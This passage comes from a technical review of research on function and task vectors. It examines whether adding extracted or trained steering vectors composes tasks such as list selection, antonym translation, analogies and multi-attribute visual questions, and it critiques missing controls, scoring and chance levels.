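| English-French | 0.45 | 0.06 |

The comparison is rough because the single-word scores leave out queries that GPT-J gets wrong when given examples, although its unfiltered single-word scores were similar. On capitalization and the past tense, having to pick the word from a list doesn't seem to lower the scores, so the weak past-tense result comes from the past-tense vector. In contrast, the antonym and French vectors work about as well on single words as the plural vector does, but they almost stop working on lists.

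No simple rule seems to separate the tasks that work with composed vectors from those that don't. Capitalization and the past tense work, and they only change a word's form. Country-capital also works, even though it requires a different word, as do antonyms and French, which fail. GPT-J's ICL score on Last-Antonym is only 0.25, so the model struggles with that task even without a composed vector.

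The scoring makes the French results look somewhat worse than they are. When Todd and colleagues injected the English-French vector into GPT-J with the query "wolf", the model answered incorrectly, but the token whose log probability rose most was "lou", the start of "loup". With "advertisement", the largest rise was for "ann", the start of the valid translation "annonce", but the dataset accepts only "publicité". ICL is scored against the same answers and still reaches 0.84 in the 70B model, so strict scoring can't explain most of the gap.

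A better vector may exist even when the extracted one is weak. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, trained function vectors on about 20 word pairs, and the results outperformed the original vectors on word-completion tasks that depend on a relation between two words. If something similar holds for list tasks, some failures that look like limits of a single vector are limits of the extraction procedure. Matching the extracted vector would then be a low standard for the composed vector where both are weak.

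### The capitalized first letter is one ready-made transformation

Last-Capitalize-First-Letter in GPT-J has one of the two highest composed scores in the tables, 0.95. Despite its name, the experiment doesn't test the combination from the start of the report, taking a first letter and capitalizing it.

The appendix to Todd and colleagues' paper almost certainly misdescribes the capitalize-first-letter task. It says the task returns the same word with its first letter capitalized, which is almost exactly how the main text defines capitalize. Other evidence suggests that the task returns only the first letter, as a capital. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* lists "remember" with the answer "R" for capitalize-first-letter, and "peach" with "Peach" for capitalize. *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (2025), which uses the same family of tasks, also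 defines capitalize-first-letter as producing a word's first letter in capital form. When Todd and colleagues decoded the task's function vector directly into tokens, the top results were "CN", "DR", "RR" and "Ct", which look like letters and abbreviations, while the capitalize vector gave whole words such as "Vanilla".

So the task is to give the capitalized first letter of the last word in a list. The composed vector is

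$$\text{First-Capitalize-First-Letter} + \text{Last-Copy} - \text{First-Copy}$$

The vector on the left comes from prompts that already demonstrate the whole transformation from "remember" to "R". The formula changes only which word the model picks. A score of 0.95 is good evidence that this swap works in GPT-J, but it doesn't measure whether separate vectors for "first letter" and "capitalize" would combine.

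Todd and colleagues also have a lowercase-first-letter task, which turns "RACE" into "r", so an experimenter could run that test on single words with lowercase-first-letter + capitalize − copy. In GPT-J, however, the lowercase-first-letter vector is one of a few that had little effect even on its own task, so a failed sum would be hard to interpret.

Newer models may be better suited to this test. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), separate function vectors for first letter and capitalize both score 1.00 on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. On the base Mistral model, the first-letter vector scores 0.96 but the capitalize vector scores only 0.06. Gemma 2 would be a reasonable model for the test, provided its first-letter vector doesn't already produce capitals.

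### Missing controls

The composition tables have no columns for the model without any vector or with only one component. For Last-Capital, the obvious components to try alone are First-Capital and Last-Copy. If we assume each does exactly what its name suggests, First-Capital alone would produce "Rome" and Last-Copy alone would produce "France", so both would score close to zero.

First-Capital is the more worrying of the two because its vector might mostly carry "name a capital" and only weakly "first". The model would then fall back on its default choice of country, and if that were usually the last one, First-Capital alone would score well on Last-Capital. Much less of the composed vector's 0.60 in GPT-J would then come from the shift from first to last.

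Hendel and colleagues' single-task results give some idea of these defaults, because they include scores with neither a vector nor examples:

| Model | First item: no vector | First item: with vector | Last item: no vector | Last item: with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.70 |

GPT-J does not strongly favor the first or last item. The original LLaMA 13B mostly repeats the first item, and so do the 7B and 30B versions (0.87 and 0.96). If Llama 2 70B also does this, a vector that only meant "name a capital" would make it answer "Rome", and its score of 0.94 on Last-Capital would require the shift to change which item it picks. This evidence is indirect, since Hendel and colleagues used different prompts, an earlier generation of LLaMA, and task vectors that replace the hidden state. Still, it makes the 70B results harder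 to attribute to a vector that only means "name a capital".

The same preference for the first item may partly explain the 13B model's 0.37, if the shift is too weak there to overcome it. But a generally weak shift can't fully explain the score, because the same kind of shift gives 0.70 on capitalization and 0.60 on companies in that model.

Counting the wrong answers would settle much of this without any new injections:

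| Answer to "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Paris | Nothing |
| Rome | The model named a capital, but for the first country |
| France | The model picked the right country, but copied it |
| Italy | The model copied the first country, so neither change took effect |
| Moscow, Beijing or Tokyo | The model named a capital, but for a country in the middle |

If most of the 13B model's errors were "Rome", the selection part of the sum would be failing, whereas if most were "France", the transformation part would be. The published accuracies don't separate the different kinds of error.

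Last-Copy alone matters because only the first token of an answer counts. A model may split a rare plural into two tokens, and the first may also be the first token of the singular. Copying the last word unchanged would then count as forming its plural. Regular past tenses have the same problem, and so do a few country-capital pairs, such as Mexico and Mexico City. Antonyms don't, because Todd and colleagues kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens. How often copying is miscounted this way is unknown, but scoring Last-Copy alone on each of the eight tasks would measure it.

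Two further comparisons would test the formula. One leaves out the subtraction and injects First-Capital + Last-Copy, to check whether removing First-Copy helps. The other takes the shift from a different pair of tasks, for example Last-Capitalize − First-Capitalize instead of Last-Copy − First-Copy. If the representations of "first" and "last" don't depend on the transformation, either shift should work about equally well on First-Capital. All the published sums use the copy tasks and go from first to last. The paper includes a task for picking the middle item but doesn't use it in a composition.

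Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the list experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, with or without these controls. Researchers have studied other questions about function vectors in somewhat newer models. For instance, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to compare the attention heads that causally drive a task with those that represent a concept stably across prompt formats. It finds very little overlap between the top heads of each kind, which suggests that function vectors carry a good deal of information about format. A rerun should therefore extract all three component vectors from prompts in the same format, so that the format enters the composed vector only once.

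### Selection and transformation as separate mechanisms

Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may work because one mechanism finds and extracts a word from the context, another transforms it, and a function vector could trigger both. Their experiments don't test this directly. If it were fully right, the shift from first to last should work whatever the transformation, and the composed vector should do about as well as the extracted one on every task. This holds in the 70B model but not in the 13B model, where the composed vector scores 0.16 higher than the extracted one on companies and 0.36 lower on capitals.

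Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) later looked more closely at the selection half. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* examines how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model finds an item of a given category, such as the fruit in a list of objects. An attention head selects which earlier tokens to read from by comparing the query state at the current token with each earlier token's key state. Sharma and colleagues took the query states from a prompt for finding the fruit in one list, inserted them into a prompt for finding the vehicle in a different list, and checked whether the model switched to the fruit in the second list.

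The model switched in 86.3% of cases with a set of 79 heads, called filter heads, and in 0.2% with the same number of function-vector heads. Disabling the filter heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5% on queries the model had answered correctly, while disabling random heads left it at 99.6%. So the model has specialized heads for selection, and they aren't the ones that supply function vectors.

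This fits the idea of separate mechanisms, but Sharma and colleagues got the 0.2% by swapping the query states of the function-vector heads, whereas a function vector consists of those heads' outputs. Their result shows that function-vector heads don't pick out the item themselves. The vector could still carry an instruction such as "take the last one", which other heads carry out in later layers.

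A bigger gap is that filter heads select by meaning, while the list experiment requires selecting by position. Sharma and colleagues found that the heads for objects also worked when the model had to find a person by profession (83.6%), but not when it had to find a rhyming word (4.1%). They describe the heads as minimally sensitive to position. A different mechanism therefore probably picks the last item of a list, and nobody seems to have isolated it in the same way.

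The results are less favorable to addition in two of Sharma and colleagues' tasks that involve position, where the model must pick the first or the last item that fits a category. The same filter heads are active in these tasks, but query states transferred poorly between them and other tasks in either direction. Sharma and colleagues infer that the category may be entangled with task-specific information in the query state. If the model represents "fruit" differently when it needs the first fruit than when it needs the last, the two parts of the task interact, and the parallelogram sum is accurate only if such interactions are small or cancel. Addition did work in a simpler case, where the two conditions were of the same kind and an item had to meet only one of them. The sum of the query states for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model select a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases.

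The order of the prompt also mattered. When the question came before the list, swapping query states had almost no effect, because the model had already marked the matching item while processing the list. Something similar could contribute to the gap between ICL and function vectors on list tasks. In a ten-example prompt, the demonstrations come before the final list, so the model can start working on the items as it processes them. An injected vector arrives only at the last token, after the model has processed the whole list without information about the task. This is true of both extracted and composed vectors, so it could lower both scores together, as happens with plurals in GPT-J, even if the addition works. An experimenter could check this by injecting the vector at every token of the list as well as at the last token.

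## Applying one task to the output of another

A summed vector for French antonyms has to make the model answer "hot" with "froid" (French for "cold"), and unlike in the list experiments, neither "cold" nor "froid" appears in the prompt. The closest published test of such a sum uses trained vectors rather than vectors extracted from attention heads.

### Training a vector for its effect

*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* starts with ten examples of a task and searches for a vector that makes Llama 3 8B answer them correctly. The model's weights stay fixed, and the vector enters at the last token in layer 4. In outline, training minimizes

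$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(x_i, y_i; \Delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_k |\Delta_k| + \lambda_2 \sum_g \lVert \Delta_g \rVert$$

where $L$ is small when the model with $\Delta$ added gives the right answer $y_i$ to the query $x_i$. The other two terms are penalties. The lasso penalty (the middle term) sums the absolute values of the vector's entries and drives many of them to exactly zero. The group lasso penalty does the same for whole blocks of entries. Without penalties, ten examples would be far too few to pin down a vector with thousands of entries.

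The sum of the antonym and English-French vectors is injected at the same layer and token. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so 28 remain to produce the antonym and translate it, considerably more than GPT-J has left after a typical injection.

If two trained vectors add up to a working compound vector, this shows that some vectors for these tasks can be added, but not that the model builds its own task representations this way. An extracted function vector comes from the model's own activations, whereas training can produce any vector with the right effect, including ones that never occur when the model performs the task by itself. There may be many such vectors. *Steerable but Not Decodable* cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all produced the same behaviour in a model.

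Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) report in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* that directly trained task vectors are more accurate than extracted ones and work at arbitrary layers and positions. Trained vectors should also carry less of the shared component that a plain sum counts twice, because the penalties discourage content that doesn't help. Some shared content probably survives, such as a push towards answering with a single word, because a model without examples needs that for every task.

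However, training does not prepare the two vectors to work together. For the query "hot", the correct answer is "cold" in the antonym examples and "chaud" in the translation examples. "Froid" is wrong in both sets, so training does not directly push either vector to raise the score of "froid". If their sum still produces "froid", that would suggest that the model has some structure that both vectors act on. For instance, the antonym vector might change the meaning of the next word while the translation vector changes its language.

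This explanation would not require the model to run one task and then the other. "Find the antonym, then translate it" has the same answer as the joint constraints "give a word that is French and means the opposite". As the earlier "hello" example showed, a sum can satisfy joint constraints if each vector alone raises the right answer enough. Yang, Cho and colleagues also find that the later layers transform a task vector's effect in a largely linear way, rotating vectors from early layers towards directions that favor the task's labels. They studied single tasks, but if two vectors also behave nearly linearly together, the joint-constraint explanation becomes more likely than a sequence of steps.

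### How strong the comparison is

For four pairs of tasks, the paper compares the sums with vectors re-optimized on ten samples of the compound task and describes the sums as "competitive". This is the right kind of comparison because the re-optimized vector has the same role as the extracted vector in the list experiments. However, there are three reasons to interpret "competitive" cautiously.

Ten samples may not be enough to train a good vector for a two-step task, which would make the re-optimized vector easy to match. The sum also uses more data. If each of its two components is trained on ten examples, the sum uses twenty, although none of them demonstrates the compound task. ICL with the same ten examples would be a useful additional comparison.

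The paper also gives no scores for the antonym vector or the translation vector alone on the compound task. Both should fail on most queries. For "hot", they should produce "cold" and "chaud" instead of "froid". But many words are spelled the same in English and French. The antonym of "impossible" is "possible" in both languages, so the antonym vector alone would produce the correct answer. Scoring each vector alone would show how much this matters, which depends on how many such words are in the test set.

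Grading is also a complication, because the paper's appendix gives the prompts for GPT-Eval, its automatic grader, only for single tasks and not for compound ones. A lenient grader might accept a French word that is only loosely opposite in meaning, or miss that an answer is in the wrong language. Lenient grading would raise the re-optimized vector's accuracy too, so it would distort the absolute accuracies more than the comparison.

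### Whether the task types fix the order

The input and output types favor applying the antonym vector before the translation vector. The antonym vector comes from English words, and the translation vector takes English words as input and produces French ones. Going from "hot" to "cold" to "froid" therefore gives each vector the kind of input its examples contain. The other order, "hot" to "chaud" to "froid", requires the antonym vector to work on French words, which its examples don't include.

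Both orders should normally lead to the same French word, but they may not when the English word is ambiguous. The antonym of "light" could be "dark", which is "sombre" in French, but a model that translates first might pick "léger" and then give its antonym, "lourd" (heavy). Both answers are reasonable, so accuracy wouldn't show which order the model used. The choice of word wouldn't be conclusive either, because a model could pick either sense for other reasons.

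A sum could therefore do very well on French antonyms even if addition were useless for tasks in which the order matters.

### Weighted sums of fine-tuned function vectors

Kang and colleagues also add trained vectors, but start training from extracted function vectors. On 15 simple tasks such as antonyms and plurals, this raises zero-shot accuracy from 54% to 87% in GPT-J and from 66% to 90% in Llama 3.1 8B. Starting from random values tends to work less well, so the extracted vector supplies something that is hard to learn from scratch in a short training run.

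They then combine the vectors to solve analogies such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to what?". The pool contains vectors for 118 relations, including opposites, part and whole, and cause and effect. For each problem, the procedure sets the weights from the complete pair:

1. Inject the vector for one relation $z$ while the model processes "blindness", and record the probability $p_z$ that it gives to "sight". Repeat this for every relation.
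2. Pass the probabilities through a softmax $\sigma$, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one.
3. Adjust the weights with a matrix $A$ and an offset $b$, which Kang and colleagues train on 2,430 other analogy problems.
4. Add the relation vectors with these weights and inject the sum while the model completes the pair that starts with "poverty".

In symbols, the weights and the composed vector are

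$$w = A\,\sigma(p) + b, \qquad v_C = \sum_z w_z v_z$$

The prompt always includes the complete pair, so the model already has one example even without a vector. An answer counts as correct if it is among the model's five most probable tokens, a looser standard than usual. The table gives accuracies on 40 "far" analogies, whose two pairs come from different domains, and on 374 questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Both kinds of sum use the adjusted weights.

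| Model | Far: no vector | Far: sum of extracted | Far: sum of fine-tuned | SAT: no vector | SAT: sum of extracted | SAT: sum of fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 22.5% | 41.0% | 44.5% | 19.8% | 23.2% | 28.6% |
| GPT-J | 42.5% | 50.5% | 61.0% | 33.4% | 36.7% | 49.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.0% | 69.0% | 74.5% | 51.9% | 52.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 56.0% | 74.0% | 52.7% | 50.1% | 58.8% |

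The paper's main text gives GPT-J's starting accuracy on far analogies as 49%, but its reported 19-point gain is consistent with the table's figure of 42.5%.

Sums of fine-tuned vectors beat the model without a vector in every row, and they also beat sums of extracted vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sum of extracted vectors doesn't help. Training therefore seems to matter for sums, though it's unclear whether fine-tuned vectors combine better or are just better individually. The far-analogy results are noisy. Each problem counts for 2.5 percentage points, and the Llama 3.1 result varied by about ten points across five runs.

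It is less clear that the weights select the right relations. If the softmax works on raw probabilities, as the printed formula implies, the weights are almost equal. Even if one relation gave "sight" a probability of 1 and the other 117 gave it 0, that relation would receive a weight of only

$$\frac{e}{e + 117} \approx 2.3\%$$

and each of the others would receive about 0.8%. Without the trained adjustment in step 3, the composed vector would then be close to a plain average of all 118 vectors. Yet this version already accounts for most of the improvement on far analogies. It takes GPT-J from 42.5% to 56.5% and Llama 3.1 8B from 57.5% to 72.0%. The actual code may differ from the formula, for example by using log probabilities, which would spread the weights much more.

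The adjustment creates a similar difficulty. Its offset $b$ adds the same vector, $\sum_z b_z v_z$, to every problem regardless of the example pair. Since training fits $b$ on analogy problems, this fixed part may only encourage the model to look for a related word. Kang and colleagues suggest that the composed vector steers models towards relations and away from loose associations between words. A general effect of that kind would help with far analogies even if the vector didn't identify any particular relation.

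The results on easier analogies fit this reading. BATS, a set of 2,000 analogies, largely uses relations that also occur in the training pool, so the method should do best there if the weights selected the right vector. But on encyclopedic relations, the sum lowers Llama 3.1's accuracy from 87.4% to 82.4% with the adjustment and to 77.9% without it. Kang and colleagues attribute such drops to larger models solving easy analogies by association, which the vector disrupts. The drops would also be explained if irrelevant relations diluted the right one in the sum.

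The results tables include no controls that use only the most heavily weighted vector or an equal average of all the vectors. Another useful control would be to calculate the weights from a different problem's example pair. If accuracy stayed high, it would not depend on the specific combination of vectors.

Whatever role the weights play, these analogies don't require the model to apply one relation to the output of another. The composed vector blends relations that might all describe the same pair of words. The experiment shows that sums of trained vectors can improve behaviour that no single training set targeted, which is a weaker result than showing that the model can run two tasks in order.

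### Looking for the parts inside a compound vector

A different approach is to start with a vector from the compound task and check whether it still triggers the simple ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, did this for two-step tasks such as turning "fast" into "Slow". They averaged the last token's hidden state over 100 prompts that demonstrated the compound task. They then replaced the hidden state with this average while the model processed a zero-shot prompt for one of the simple tasks. Their score is

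$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{best accuracy over layers} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}{\text{ICL accuracy} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}$$

so 1 means that the compound vector recovers everything that examples of the simple task would provide. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Compound task | First step alone | Second step alone |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then capitalize | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Country to capital, then lowercase | 0.88 | 0.49 |
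| Antonym, then English to Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Pick the last item, then name its capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Pick the last item, then give its first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |
| Pick the adjective, then give its antonym | 0.38 | 0.94 |

The average of 0.66 is weaker evidence that compound vectors contain reusable parts than it looks, because several of the high scores have a simpler explanation. When the query is a single country, that country is also the last item, so "pick the last item, then name its capital" has the same answer as "name its capital". A vector for the whole task should therefore score well even without separate parts. The same applies to the other two tasks that begin with picking an item.

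The tasks that begin with an antonym or a capital are more informative, because doing the whole task gives the wrong answer for either step alone. A vector that makes the model output "Slow" fails when the correct answer is "slow" or "Fast", if scoring is case-sensitive. The 0.92 for antonyms therefore suggests that at some layer, the hidden state triggers the antonym task without capitalization. The second step is much harder to isolate. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may depend on the result of the first. That would be a problem for adding vectors, because a capitalization vector taken from ordinary words might differ from the one the model uses on an antonym it has just produced.

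Each step uses its own best layer, so the two scores in a row may come from different vectors. The table therefore can't show that any one vector is the sum of two parts. A closer reverse test would subtract an antonym vector from the vector for Spanish antonyms and check whether the remainder translates "fast" as "rápido".

Harder tasks may also need more than one vector. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina), a study of 3,096 tasks on Llama 3 8B, reports that complex tasks rely on several subtask-specific vectors. If that is right, a sum injected at one token could fail on such tasks even if each component vector were perfect.

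### First letter plus capitalization remains untested

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether adding an extracted first-letter vector to an extracted capitalization vector makes a model respond to "hello" with "H". Outside the list experiments, there seem to be no published tests of any other sequence built from extracted function vectors either.

Function vectors exist for both component tasks, but they are less reliable than one would expect from their best scores. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, the first-letter vectors average between 0.36 and 0.78 across eight prompt templates on six models. The capitalization vectors average between 0.41 and 0.87 on the Llama and Gemma models and below 0.09 on the Mistral models.

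Even the first-letter scoring may be too lenient for this purpose. The study counts an answer as correct if it contains the expected string, and checks case only for the capitalization task. Read literally, this rule would accept both "H" and "hello" as the first letter of "hello". A first-letter vector could therefore score perfectly even if it already capitalized its output or repeated the whole word. A test of the summed vectors needs to require exact answers, including the correct case.

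The study also varies the strength of the injection, multiplying each vector by factors from 0.5 to 5, and reports the best accuracy over all factors and layers. An experimenter who tunes the sum this way should tune each component equally and choose the settings on separate examples. Otherwise, the sum might score higher only because the experimenter tried more settings for it.

A successful sum might also look quite different from the vector extracted from the compound task. When Kang and colleagues decoded their vector for giving a capitalized first letter, the top tokens included "acronym", "initials" and "abbre". The model may therefore treat this as the familiar task of writing initials, without separately finding a letter and capitalizing it. Capitalized antonyms would be a better test of a sequence. If the prompt is "fast", the answer "Slow" doesn't appear in it, and this type of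 output has no common name. A partial failure would also be easy to recognize, because the two component vectors should produce "slow" and "Fast".

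## Combining visual attributes in vision-language models

Addition should work better for joint constraints than for a sequence such as capitalized antonyms, because neither task depends on the other's result. The main test so far uses vision-language models. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which a language model processes alongside the text tokens, so an experimenter can extract and inject task vectors much as in a text-only model. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo et al., 2025) found that a task vector from a base language model still works in the vision-language model fine-tuned from it.

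### Adding one vector per attribute

Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, took a separate vector for each visual attribute and tested the plain sum of these vectors on questions about two or three attributes at once. Their images come from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple solids, and GQA, a set of photographs. CLEVR supplies five attributes (shape, color, material, size and position), which make ten pairs, while GQA supplies only the first three, which make three pairs.

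A prompt consists of an image, a short description and an arrow, and the answer in the paper's examples is "yes" or "no":

> (image) cube → yes
>
> (image) red cube → no

The first line belongs to the shape task and the second to a compound task. Shi and colleagues put three such examples before a fixed dummy query and recorded the hidden state of the last text token at one layer. They then added the vectors for two attributes at the same layer and token while the model processed a new image and description without examples:

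$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{query}} + \theta_1 + \theta_2$$

They ran this on IDEFICS-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, with 200 test items per task and three random seeds.

The vectors are whole hidden states, like those of Hendel and colleagues, so anything the prompts have in common appears twice in the plain sum. Shi and colleagues use the best injection layer for each task. If they chose it using the test items, all the scores are somewhat too high.

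### Results for IDEFICS-8B

The random sum in the last column adds two attribute vectors drawn at random. The averages are calculated from the other rows.

| Attributes | ICL | Extracted vector | Plain sum | Random sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR: color, material | 0.92 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.22 |
| CLEVR: color, size | 0.76 | 0.85 ± 0.12 | 0.63 ± 0.24 | 0.44 |
| CLEVR: shape, color | 0.83 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.34 | 0.41 |
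| CLEVR: shape, position | 0.80 | 0.69 ± 0.39 | 0.67 ± 0.16 | 0.39 |
| CLEVR: size, position | 0.69 | 0.44 ± 0.21 | 0.56 ± 0.32 | 0.37 |
| CLEVR: shape, material | 0.76 | 0.70 ± 0.11 | 0.71 ± 0.09 | 0.40 |
| CLEVR: shape, size | 0.68 | 0.74 ± 0.10 | 0.67 ± 0.14 | 0.42 |
| CLEVR: size, material | 0.59 | 0.51 ± 0.13 | 0.49 ± 0.12 | 0.38 |
| CLEVR: position, material | 0.65 | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 0.61 ± 0.11 | 0.40 |
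| CLEVR: color, position | 0.67 | 0.63 ± 0.14 | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.43 |
| GQA: shape, color | 0.74 | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 0.21 |
| GQA: shape, material | 0.71 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.10 | 0.37 |
| GQA: color, material | 0.69 | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Unweighted average | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.36 |

The sum scores higher than the extracted vector on eight of the 13 pairs, but seven of the 13 differences are 0.02 or less, so the count means little. Their average scores are about the same, and both are well above the random sum's. The difference between them is clearly larger than the variation across seeds only for color and material in CLEVR, where the sum nearly matches ICL.

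The large deficit on shape and color (0.76 against 0.97) probably comes from one seed. If the ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds, a mean of 0.76 with a deviation of 0.34 is only possible if one seed scored about 0.36 and the other two above 0.9. Similarly, the extracted vector for shape and position had one seed near 0.25 and two above 0.8. A bad sample of examples can apparently ruin either kind of vector, and three seeds are too few to average out the effect. These inferred scores are tentative because at least one spread in the paper (0.95 ± 0.13, for ICL in LLaVA) is too large to be a standard deviation over three accuracies.

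### The missing chance level

The chance level for yes-or-no questions is 50% if half the answers are "yes", but Shi and colleagues don't report the proportion of "yes" answers. They marked the question about dataset statistics as not applicable in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) they filed with the paper.

The proportion could be far from half. If an object has the named color half the time and, independently, the named shape half the time, the correct answer is "yes" only a quarter of the time, and a model that always answers "no" scores 75%.

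Two of LLaVA's results suggest that some tasks are this lopsided. Its extracted vectors score 0.81 on shape and position and 0.95 on size and position, both with a spread of 0.00. All seeds use the same 200 test items, so a model that always gives the same answer would get the same score every time. If LLaVA did this, 95% of the size-and-position questions have the same answer, and always giving that answer would score much higher than IDEFICS-8B did with the sum (0.56) or ICL (0.69).

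Scores below 50% could also come from answers in the wrong format. Without a vector or examples, the models scored 0.00 on nearly every task for which the paper gives that figure, presumably because they continued with something other than "yes" or "no". A vector therefore has to elicit the right format as well as the right answer, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between failures of the two. On color and material, the sum scored 0.90 and the random sum scored 0.22. The random sum may have broken the format, or it may have made the model answer "yes" to everything in a task where 22% of the correct answers are "yes".

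A bias towards one word is a realistic concern. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) remapped a task's output labels without changing the task. The unmodified models followed the new labels, but the effect of the injected vector did not reverse with them, and part of it stayed attached to the same literal word. Swapping "yes" and "no" in the examples would be an easy way to check for this bias in the visual tasks, as would counting each answer under each vector.

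### LLaVA and Qwen2-VL

On GQA, the sums work about as well in the other two models as in IDEFICS-8B. They score 0.61 to 0.69 in LLaVA and 0.58 to 0.62 in Qwen2-VL, within 0.04 of the extracted vectors. On the five CLEVR pairs that Shi and colleagues report for these models, the sums fail:

| CLEVR attributes | LLaVA: ICL | extracted | sum | Qwen2-VL: ICL | extracted | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
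| Color, material | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Color, size | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Shape, color | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Shape, position | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Size, position | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

For LLaVA, the extracted vector does no better than the sum in the first three rows, so these are failures of the vector method. The Qwen2-VL results are stronger evidence against addition. Its extracted vectors match or beat ICL on all five pairs, so a single vector can trigger these tasks, but the sum never scores above 0.25.

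One possible reason is that the sum is too long. If much of each vector is common to all the prompts, the sum is considerably longer than the extracted vector and may push the hidden state too far. Halving the sum would test this. But length may not be the only problem. Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision–Language Models*, intervened on sets of features that a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into many sparsely active components) had found in a vision-language model. Intervening on the features for one task modestly improved reasoning accuracy, but intervening on the features for two tasks together lowered it and caused large unintended changes in the model's predictions, even when the size of the intervention was the same.

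The tables for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL also lack random sums, which matters because a vector's specificity can vary between models. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, a function vector in a Llama model had a normalized effect of 0.82, while four comparison vectors of equal length had at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right function vector had an effect of 0.54, and three comparison vectors had 0.61 to 0.67. A good score for a sum in such a model would be weak evidence of which vectors went into it.

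### Two examples or three

In the text of their paper, Shi and colleagues give shape and color on CLEVR as an example of IDEFICS-8B's strong additivity. There, with vectors extracted using two examples, the sum scores slightly higher than the extracted vector (0.71 versus 0.68). In the main results table, which uses three examples, the sum scores much lower (0.76 versus 0.97).

The text likewise gives 0.73 and 0.50 for Qwen2-VL, while the three-example table gives 0.35 and 0.18. With a third example in the prompt, Qwen2-VL's ICL score on this pair drops from 0.75 to 0.34, but the score for LLaVA's extracted vector for shape and color in GQA rises from 0.01 to 0.65. One extra example seems unlikely to cause all of these changes, so the two sets of runs probably differ in something else, and I would not infer a trend from them.

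### Questions about three attributes

Shi and colleagues also added three vectors at a time, presumably in IDEFICS-8B, and give no spreads for these scores:

| CLEVR attributes | Extracted vector | Plain sum | Sum minus extracted | Random sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color, size, material | 0.86 | 0.96 | +0.10 | 0.58 |
| Shape, color, size | 0.87 | 0.90 | +0.03 | 0.56 |
| Shape, color, position | 0.77 | 0.52 | −0.25 | 0.37 |
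| Shape, material, position | 0.57 | 0.62 | +0.05 | 0.43 |

The sum fails on the task that combines shape, color and position. Both tasks that include position score lower than the other two, and Shi and colleagues suggest that attributes of the object itself combine more easily. But the sum scores slightly higher than the extracted vector on shape, material and position, so including position doesn't always make addition fail.

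The high scores are more surprising than the failure, because an additional condition should make a question harder. Color, size and material together score 0.96, although two of their pairs, color with size and size with material, score only 0.63 and 0.49. The reason may be that adding a condition leaves fewer "yes" answers if the attributes vary independently, so a model biased towards "no" would score higher on three attributes than on two. The random sums also rise, to 0.58 and 0.56 on the first two tasks, which fits this explanation.

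### Cosine similarity as evidence of additivity

Accuracy is only part of the case for addition. Shi and colleagues also compared the vectors directly, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. These are the ranges over eight middle layers on CLEVR:

| Model | Extracted vector and plain sum | Extracted vector and random sum |
|---|---|---|
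| IDEFICS-8B | 0.74–0.83 | 0.62–0.71 |
| LLaVA | 0.86–0.90 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.85–0.90 | 0.76–0.80 |

The similarity is highest in the two models where the sums fail. Even a random sum in LLaVA or Qwen2-VL is about as close to the extracted vector as the correct sum is in IDEFICS-8B.

A part common to all the vectors would produce this pattern. Suppose each attribute vector is $c + a_i$, where the shared part $c$ has length 2 and the attribute parts have length 1, all at right angles to one another. If addition worked perfectly, the extracted vector for attributes 1 and 2 would be $c + a_1 + a_2$. Its cosine similarity with the correct sum is

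$$\frac{(c + a_1 + a_2)\cdot(2c + a_1 + a_2)}{\sqrt{6}\,\sqrt{18}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{108}} \approx 0.96$$

and with the sum for two entirely wrong attributes, $2c + a_3 + a_4$, it is $8/\sqrt{108} \approx 0.77$. The correct sum is also 1.7 times as long as the extracted vector, which cosine similarity ignores but the model may not.

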